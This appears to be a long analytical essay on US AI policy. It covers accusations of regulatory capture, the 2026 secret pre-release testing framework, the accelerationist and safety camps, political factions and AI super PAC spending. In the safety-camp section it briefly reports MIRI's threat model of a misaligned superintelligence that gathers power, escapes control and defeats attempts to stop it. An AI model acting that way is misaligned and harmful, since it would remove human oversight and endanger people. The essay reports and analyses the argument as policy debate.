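| Status | Elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". |
| Academic capture | University researchers depend on companies for money and computing power. |
| Media capture | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets. |
| Capture of private regulators | AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they may assess. |
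| Public relations | A trade association spent $25 million advertising good uses of AI. |

Several of these possible signs of capture can also appear when nothing is wrong. For example, NIST asks for comments on its drafts, and a company that sends some is taking part in an ordinary consultation.

Wei and colleagues also discuss voluntary commitments as a form of agenda-setting. Some experts in the study worried that the 2023 White House commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation, because legislators might start from the companies' own practices. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

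Most of the experts did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. When they described what capture might look like, a majority worried about weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using policy against competitors, and two of those were sceptical. One said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". But a former congressional staffer thought large companies would benefit from turning their existing practices into law, because they would have little more to spend and their competitors would have to catch up.

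This is weak evidence against the accelerationist version of the charge. The sample was small and not random, and it left out the developers who would feel a barrier to entry first. The study also records expert opinion and does not measure how often capture occurs. For example, agenda-setting scored 15 because experts in 15 interviews thought it important.

### Who spoke at the Senate hearings

Agenda-setting leaves traces in public records. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for them in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values,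 which called for light regulation.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her numbers are less clear. In one place she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. By the appendix's categories, eight of the 21 belonged only to the technology industry, and three belonged both to it and to academia or AI ethics research. Another two had left the industry. The industry share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether one includes the last two groups. The three witnesses with mixed affiliations include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so a high count of industry witnesses need not mean that senators heard mostly from opponents of regulation.

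One exchange does fit her account well. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but admitted that OpenAI's current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that current systems could not do either.

Other examples don't show senators following industry's lead. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The most extravagant estimate of AI's value, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the letter calling for a pause. Industry witnesses and senators evidently shared many assumptions, but the transcripts can't show where the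 senators got them. Leach also doesn't trace any particular law, or the failure of one, to the witnesses' testimony.

### The testing framework of 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is a more concrete case because it led to a specific text that companies helped to shape. It gave officials 60 days to complete tasks that included developing a classified way to measure how well an advanced model can hack, with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold.

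Officials also had to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order therefore required consultation, and most of it was with the largest developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August officials went over the finished framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller ones, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). However, Semafor's *White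 House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even the leading developers had not seen the details before that meeting. If so, the government kept control of the final wording, which counts a little against capture.

#### Why officials withheld the text

The order classified the hacking tests and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about publication, a White House official told Axios that unclassified material isn't necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. With this answer, the official claimed a right to keep the text private but gave no reason for doing so.

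The government later gave legal grounds for withholding the text. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself.

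The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another law, and internal or privileged government communications. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The last is an odd reason to withhold a text that officials had already reviewed with companies.

There are more innocent explanations for the secrecy. A Semafor columnist thought the government was hiding little, because it had not yet worked out how to evaluate the models. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that some details should stay secret because they could help someone attack computer systems. But officials could presumably publish the procedure and keep the hacking tests classified, as the order allows. Cato also warns that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism whenever the government approves a model.

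#### What smaller laboratories objected to

Smaller developers had a practical complaint. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company that wasn't at the meeting would find it hard to know whether its next model was likely to be covered.

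Open models appear to be outside the framework, which could help or hurt their developers. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, which may let them catch up with the leaders, but some of these developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open models were also largely absent from the preview of the text. A coalition of groups from left and right called for the text to be published.

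The worry here is that incumbents would gain from the government's apparent endorsement. This differs from the fixed-cost argument, since review takes up the leading developers' time without burdening exempt startups. It is unclear whether customers care about such an endorsement, but it should be possible to find out by asking them or by comparing sales of open and closed models before and after a review.

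#### Why some call it licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a general release in July.

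The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now treat government requests as commands because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. It says that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps did. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw OpenAI's case as the sign that the government wasn't singling out only Anthropic. People well to the right of the Center for American Progress agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the order sets up a preapproval system that is involuntary in practice, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy.

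The argument is persuasive about those two releases. But the power to block a model came from export controls, which the Commerce Department used seven weeks before officials finished the framework. Publishing or even abolishing the framework would leave that power in place.

Andreessen's theory of capture also predicts licensing, but as something incumbents want. Here the government forced one incumbent to withdraw its best products and delayed another's launch. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* offers a better explanation, which is that Trump prefers to govern through broad personal discretion and bypass ordinary rules. Capture could still follow, because a company that wins the president's favour may get faster approvals than its rivals.

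### Two opposite accusations

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about why people should take the dangers of AI seriously. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups.

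Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He said Anthropic had backed this exemption for smaller companies and that startups were among its most important customers.

Amodei's reply answers the claim about startups well, at least for SB 53. Colorado's law on high-risk uses of AI is a more plausible burden on small companies, but Sacks would need to show that Anthropic's warnings led to it. A narrower version of his charge still holds, because SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic already did this, so complying was easier for Anthropic than for rivals with no framework. The former congressional staffer described this advantage to Wei and colleagues.

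Even then, Sacks would have to show that the law is bad for the public. Much of the quarrel was about whether Anthropic's fears are sincere, which doesn't matter under Wei and colleagues' definition. A company that is sincerely afraid could still persuade a legislature to pass a harmful law, and a law could be good even if a company lobbied for it to hurt a competitor.

Anthropic has had remarkably little success at regulatory capture in Washington. On top of the export controls, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply chain risk". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge found the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that Anthropic had argued the government should be able to block unsafe models, but got an "arbitrary,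 post-hoc system" instead.

The opposite accusation is that companies and investors who dislike regulation have captured the White House. The best evidence for this is the order shelved in May after calls from Sacks and others, which Mitchell (2026) also reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Sacks, a venture capitalist who went to work for the government, fits Wei and colleagues' definition of the revolving door.

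Trump gave a different reason for the delay. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, quotes him as saying that the United States led China in AI and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He had also campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order, so voters had some idea of what he would do. If he believed all this before anyone called him, he would probably have hesitated anyway. But companies have told policymakers for years that regulation would help China, so his belief could also be the result of successful agenda-setting.

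Later events fit this accusation less well. Trump signed a similar order twelve days after the planned ceremony, and the export controls followed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, executives who had supported his deregulation were calling his crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. These companies had much less influence in June than in May. They may still have captured one part of policy, such as whether there is a federal law, while losing control of another.

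Both accusers also have something to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose complaints about capture serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen and his firm among their examples.

### Observable tests

A person who suspects capture can look for evidence in four places without having to read anybody's mind.

One test is who drafted the text. If a company's proposed wording appears in the final version, the company had influence, though its wording may have been the best available. The wording is stronger evidence of capture if officials had no other draft to compare it with, or never rejected anything the company wanted. The earliest meetings deserve attention too, because an expert from a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry's influence may matter most before a draft exists. The 2026 White House accord looks worse on this test than the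 testing framework. Mark Zuckerberg said that company leaders had drafted the accord's principles, whereas three companies commented on a draft of the framework. But without the drafts, nobody can check how much those comments changed the framework.

It is easier to see whom a law burdens when it has a clear threshold. SB 53 places most of its burden on large developers, including the one that Sacks accused of wanting it. The framework's delay also falls on the leading closed developers, and Nolan reports that their own employees would have limited access to a model during the review. A rule that burdens its supporters more than their competitors is poor evidence of capture, unless the supporters get something valuable in return, such as, possibly, the "government-approved" label.

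The framework does worst on the test of access to its text. The public can't read it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they would include any foreign government. The administration has also reduced what outsiders can learn in other ways. It told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the department's AI centre, apparently the same unit under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy like this would help a company that had captured the framework, but it would equally help a president who wanted to control the companies, so it is more a reason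 to demand the text than proof of capture.

The most useful comparison is between what companies asked for and what they got. The draft order in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, and Trump signed an order with 30. The officials therefore got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut, or almost four-fifths. The ban on compulsory licensing, however, was already in the May draft, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes, so the calls to Trump that month can't explain it.

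This comparison needs care because companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI supported the order in May, while Musk and Zuckerberg resisted it. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies are far less supportive of regulation in private than in public, so press releases are a poor record of their demands. Officials could publish a list of their meetings with lobbyists, although one of the experts thought this would help only slightly.

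Even a large concession meets only half of the definition of capture. To call the shorter review capture, a critic would have to show that a 90-day review would find dangers that a 30-day review would miss. The government's testers are best placed to know, but they have stopped publishing their reports.

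## The accelerationist and safety camps, and how far two camps describe the debate

People who accuse each other of capture tend to belong to one of two camps. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with few AI-specific rules. The safety camp wants to constrain development because advanced systems could do catastrophic harm. Journalists often describe the whole AI debate as a contest between the two, a habit that dates largely from 2023.

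### How the camps formed

The safety camp came before the accelerationist camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, began working on the risks of AI in 2005. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, people in the technology industry supported such work more as a gesture of goodwill than because they took it seriously.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos announced it in a post he later admitted was a bit of a joke. Forbes identified him in 2023 as Guillaume Verdon. The movement's name mocks the effective altruists, who had long promoted AI safety.

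After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fear of AI spread to many of the people building it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

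The sentence committed its signatories to very little. A person could sign it and then campaign for a ban, ask for a licensing system, or keep building more powerful models in the belief that somebody less careful would otherwise build them first. The three chief executives continued to build such models after signing.

Accelerationists took the statement as a sign that technologists had lost their nerve. A week later, Marc Andreessen published an essay of almost 7,000 words attacking "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). On 16 October he set out a much broader creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which named two founders of e/acc among his "patron saints" and listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as names for a single campaign against technology. The investor pledge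 appeared four weeks later, and his response, "Absolutely not", was consistent with the manifesto.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Three days after the pledge was launched, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of the company's 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign, and Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman. He was chief executive again four days after his dismissal, according to Good Morning America.

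The Free Press presented these events as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future", with effective altruists on one side and e/acc on the other. In *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, Lichtenberg (2023) describes how Andreessen spent the weekend posting angrily about doomers. Axios thought nothing had better illustrated the divide among investors.

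Later evidence fits this story badly. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary of the review, the board acted because it had stopped trusting Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. A committee of OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, which is a reason for caution, but former directors gave much the same account in May 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest.

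Safety did play some part. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board doubted its control over the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But a director can care more about a chief executive's honesty as the technology becomes more dangerous without wanting to slow its development. Altman was also an odd hero for the accelerationists, since he had signed the extinction statement six months earlier and had asked the Senate to regulate AI.

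### The accelerationists' reasons

The e/acc movement's founding argument starts from physics. In July 2022, beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it to maintain and copy themselves. Life is one such arrangement, and intelligence helps it find more energy.
2. Markets do the same on a larger scale. Companies compete for resources, and the resources go to those that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
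3. This process needs variety. In population genetics, Fisher's theorem says that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.
4. Regulators reduce variety, and they rely on crude models of a system too complex to predict. Heavy regulation therefore slows civilisation down.

The first step explains at most what tends to happen, and what tends to happen may not be good. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is to recycle her nutrients. The third step is more interesting, but selection only improves a population if some of its members survive the failures. Variety among startups is useful because a bad startup usually goes bankrupt alone, whereas the safety camp is worried about a failure that nobody survives.

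Andreessen argues from economics and history instead. He thinks AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and wartime accidents, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it not been delayed "a form of murder". His main historical example is nuclear power, which he believes excessive precaution held back, causing enormous harm. He also cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

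He is right that delay has victims, and that they are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are. But the Nordhaus figure helps his case less than it seems to. If most of a technology's benefits go to people other than its maker, much of the harm may fall on other people too. A company's own interest in avoiding harm would then be too weak, which is an ordinary economic reason for regulation.

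Accelerationists also disagree about what they are accelerating towards. The e/acc notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and look forward to intelligence moving into machines. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us" and that humans will remain "the masters of technology". E/acc's founders do not oppose all safety research. Bayeslord, another founder, said that work to make AI reliable was valuable, and that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

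### The safety camp's reasons

MIRI's 2025 text *The Problem* gives the argument in its strictest form. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are worth a lot of money. A superintelligence, meaning a system well beyond human ability, might have goals that differ from ours. It would then gather resources and power, and keeping humans around is "unlikely to be the most efficient solution to any problem" it has. It could also defeat any attempt to stop it. MIRI concludes that governments must agree on a way to halt development, an "off switch", before anyone builds a superintelligence.

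Most of the safety camp relies on a much weaker claim than this. To support the extinction statement, a person only has to think that the chance of disaster is too high to ignore. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lose a million lives. If the delay also removed a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives on average. If it removed a 0.01% chance, it would save 800,000, fewer than the million lost. Andreessen and his opponents could agree on the value of every life in this calculation and still disagree about the delay, because nobody knows how to measure the risk or how much of it a year's delay would remove.

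The camps divide over China in a similar way. Andreessen writes that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals", so for him a slower America means a stronger China. The safety camp replies that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it, and both countries have an interest in stopping. The Center for AI Safety pointed to past cooperation over nuclear weapons, and professors at Chinese universities signed its statement. The safety camp's reply works if the danger is losing control of a system, but less well if a powerful system obeys its owner, because then it matters a good deal who the owner is.

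The camps also trust different institutions. Accelerationists rely on competition to correct mistakes and distrust the state and large firms that it protects. Andreessen's list of enemies includes "statism", "monopolies" and "cartels". Safety advocates see competition between laboratories as part of the danger. MIRI thinks the laboratories are not taking the problem seriously and wants governments to step in. Many people on both sides distrust the leading AI companies, but they disagree about whether government would restrain those companies or protect them.

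### A third group

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, add a third group, scholars who study the harms AI already causes, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. They took one text from each group (MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR) and compared them on four dimensions.

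| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The future** | Humanity survives only if it prevents misaligned superintelligence | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| **Social order** | Careless institutions put everyone at risk | Builders lead and markets spread the gains | Communities share in decisions, and researchers pay them for their work |
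| **Science and technology** | AI may take over research and escape control | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and not building something can be right |
| **Human agency** | Governments must act together very soon | Entrepreneurs must be free to act | People must organise from below |

DAIR fits neither camp. It wants some AI systems never to be built, which puts it at odds with Andreessen, but it regards talk of extinction as a distraction from the people AI is harming now. A legislator who heard only from accelerationists and the safety camp would miss this view, which Oldenburg and Papyshev say informed the European Union's AI Act.

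Their main finding is that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. The two researchers recommend a more pragmatic approach that adjusts rules as evidence comes in. They seem to stretch the word "deterministic". Someone who warns that a car will hit a wall unless the driver brakes believes the driver has a choice, and MIRI and DAIR both give warnings of this kind. The charge fits Andreessen better, because he treats markets as the only way to achieve prosperity.

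The study also can't show how common these views are, because it uses one text to represent each group, and MIRI is at the far end of the safety camp. Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of determinism in policy, for example in President Biden's 2023 order, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and such a threshold may just be a convenient way to pick out the largest models.

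### The quarrel over present and future harms

The disagreement between DAIR's allies and the safety camp is separate from the one between accelerationists and their opponents. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in its 2023 letter, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies. They thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examine this conflict in *Views on AI aren't binary* and call the two stereotypes "Ethics" (present harms) and "Alignment" (future loss of control).

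Alignment researchers generally expect that somebody will eventually build autonomous systems that people cannot control, while Ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers give most weight to the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give most weight to the interests of those who already carry the heaviest burdens. The two groups also come from different academic disciplines and seldom talk to each other.

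But both groups think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues also list questions on which people's views don't fit either stereotype, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open models will become a significant risk. A person could fear a future superintelligence and still think companies exploit that fear for publicity. Bristow and colleagues mention e/acc as one of many other groups, along with security professionals, open-source developers and people in poorer countries.

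Their list has nine such questions. If each had a yes-or-no answer, there would be 512 possible combinations, and two camps would account for two of them. How well two camps describe the debate depends on how strongly people's answers correlate. If nearly everyone who said yes to the first question also said yes to the other eight, two camps would describe it quite well. Bristow and colleagues concede that the answers may correlate with the divide, but they don't measure how strongly. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all of their examples. Their case is strongest where they can point to people who hold mixed views, and there were many such people in the politics of the next two years.

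### Safety advocates who want to build, and those who want a ban

In 2023 the chief executives of the leading laboratories signed the same one-sentence statement as their critics. The statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 was much harder for the executives to sign, because it called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for building it. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but none of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies did.

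Safety advocates who work with or inside the laboratories often argue that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, because of commercial pressure or China. They would rather a careful company got there first. Some also object to a ban, arguing that nobody has agreed on a definition of superintelligence and that a ban could drive the work into secret projects. Supporters of a ban answer that lawmakers can settle definitions once they have decided to act. They see the race itself as the danger, so they think a careful company that joins it makes the problem worse.

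This disagreement affects how people judge voluntary commitments. Someone who trusts a careful developer to lead may accept the developer's promises, at least for a time. Someone who wants development to stop will compare those promises with the rule that a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. The division isn't absolute, since Anthropic builds frontier models and also supported a binding law in California.

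### Technologists and populists on the right

Republicans divide in another way. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* names four impulses that conservatives bring to AI: small government, suspicion of technology companies, protection of American jobs, and American supremacy. Someone who cares most about supremacy may want data centres built as fast as possible, while someone who cares most about jobs may want to slow down the systems those data centres run. Conservatives who are suspicious of large companies favour regulation that advocates of small government oppose.

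David Sacks represents the technologists. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is the best-known populist. Bannon told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the conflict over AI regulation was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". He also signed the statement against superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Bannon and Sacks both support Trump, but Bannon's position on superintelligence is closer to Hinton's than to Sacks's.

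### A map with six factions

By autumn 2026, journalists had begun to drop the two-camp description. An NPR guide by McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies" rather than two opposing sides. The Higher Ground Institute publishes a more detailed map by its executive director, Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, which she updated on 6 November, three days after the midterm elections. She names six factions:

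- The Tech Right, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. It wants one federal law to override those of the states.
- AI Safety, with money from Anthropic and its staff, believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading laboratories.
- AI Populists draw on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They object to the people who control AI more than to the technology.
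- AI Ethics has influence on policy but spends nothing on elections.
- MAGA Populists include many of the conservative voters who have turned against data centres.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Gage points out that a widely used tracker of election spending obscures the factions by sorting political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" label covers both AI Safety and the AI Populists, which can support the same bill and still be rivals. The populists want AI industry money to become politically toxic, while Anthropic's money funds much of the AI Safety faction's work.

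She designed her map for American politics, so it is of little use for understanding developers or governments elsewhere. It also treats AI Safety as a single faction, even though a supporter of a ban might regard Anthropic as an opponent. She could also have drawn more or fewer than six groups. Two may be enough to describe a vote on one bill, but predicting the next alliance takes more than two.

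### Why the camps do not match the parties

Accelerationism began with supporters on both the left and the right. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc followers, reported in The New Atlantis, split about evenly between the two, and Andreessen wrote that techno-optimists included both. AI Safety and the Tech Right each run separate political committees for Democrats and for Republicans, which suggests that neither faction belongs to one party.

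One reason is that AI raises many separate issues, and each brings together different allies. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on government surveillance. Those libertarians might well oppose him on a rule about AI and jobs. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI in 2025, the opponents included the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, Bannon and the Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. They all wanted states to keep their powers but would probably have disagreed about how states should use them.

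Alliances like these predate the current AI boom. Lawfare notes that Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar has worked with Republican Josh Hawley against monopolies, and that Democrat Richard Blumenthal has worked with Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety. Both parties include people who distrust large technology companies, and AI gave them a new reason to cooperate.

Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, thinks populism versus institutionalism is a better way to frame the debate in American politics. In that frame, Republicans should be the party that protects ordinary people from AI companies. But he thinks Trump's order on AI "shattered" this frame too, because it serves economic elites at the expense of the consumer protections populists want.

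The division into two camps fits Democrats a little better than Republicans. Leicht thinks the left has not yet faced a major AI policy question on which its commitments conflict. Republicans have already faced several. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that the technologists gave Trump expertise, business connections and campaign money, and in return gained great influence over policies that few voters were watching. Unlike the Christian right and the populists, they did not bring a large bloc of voters, so their influence is likely to weaken as more voters care about AI.

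## What the division has done to elections and legislation

In December 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen rejected the investor pledge, his co-founder Ben Horowitz announced in a post called *Politics and the Future* that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would fund political candidates for the first time. The firm would judge candidates on technology alone, supporting those who shared its optimism and opposing those who wanted to hold technology back.

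The firm already had a model in cryptocurrency, where it gave heavily to Fairshake, a super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulation, and spending on behalf of allies in both parties. By 2026 both sides of the AI debate had their own super PACs.

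### A veto and a vote

The camps had their first big legislative contest in California. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and eventually hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

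Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and scale, when a smaller model in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. But the cost threshold of $100 million was what exempted startups. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, so the opponents had won a delay and a weaker law but had not stopped California from regulating large developers.

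Accelerationists then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, tied a version of this moratorium to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

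The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium did not necessarily all want states to regulate AI. Cruz voted for removal once he could see that he would lose, and he still wants a federal law that deals with the states' rules. The vote did show that a moratorium with no federal safeguards in its place could not pass.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future, the largest accelerationist super PAC, launched eight weeks later with about $100 million in backing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported at the launch that it would back candidates of both parties and follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. Gage reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The super PAC's main demand is federal preemption of state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026)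 reports the industry's argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development.

Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose it. According to an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026), Anthropic first gave $20 million in February 2026 to a related non-profit, Public First Action. The non-profit "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million by November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

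Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, according to Sledge. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period. Other donors may have supplied that sum. Even so, the restriction may mean less than it seems, because when Anthropic pays for a non-profit's policy work, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

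Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's political spending, told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That is true of the largest donors but not of the staff. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Some OpenAI employees gave to the other side. The Democratic investor Ron Conway, another Leading the Future donor, regretted giving, according to his spokesman.

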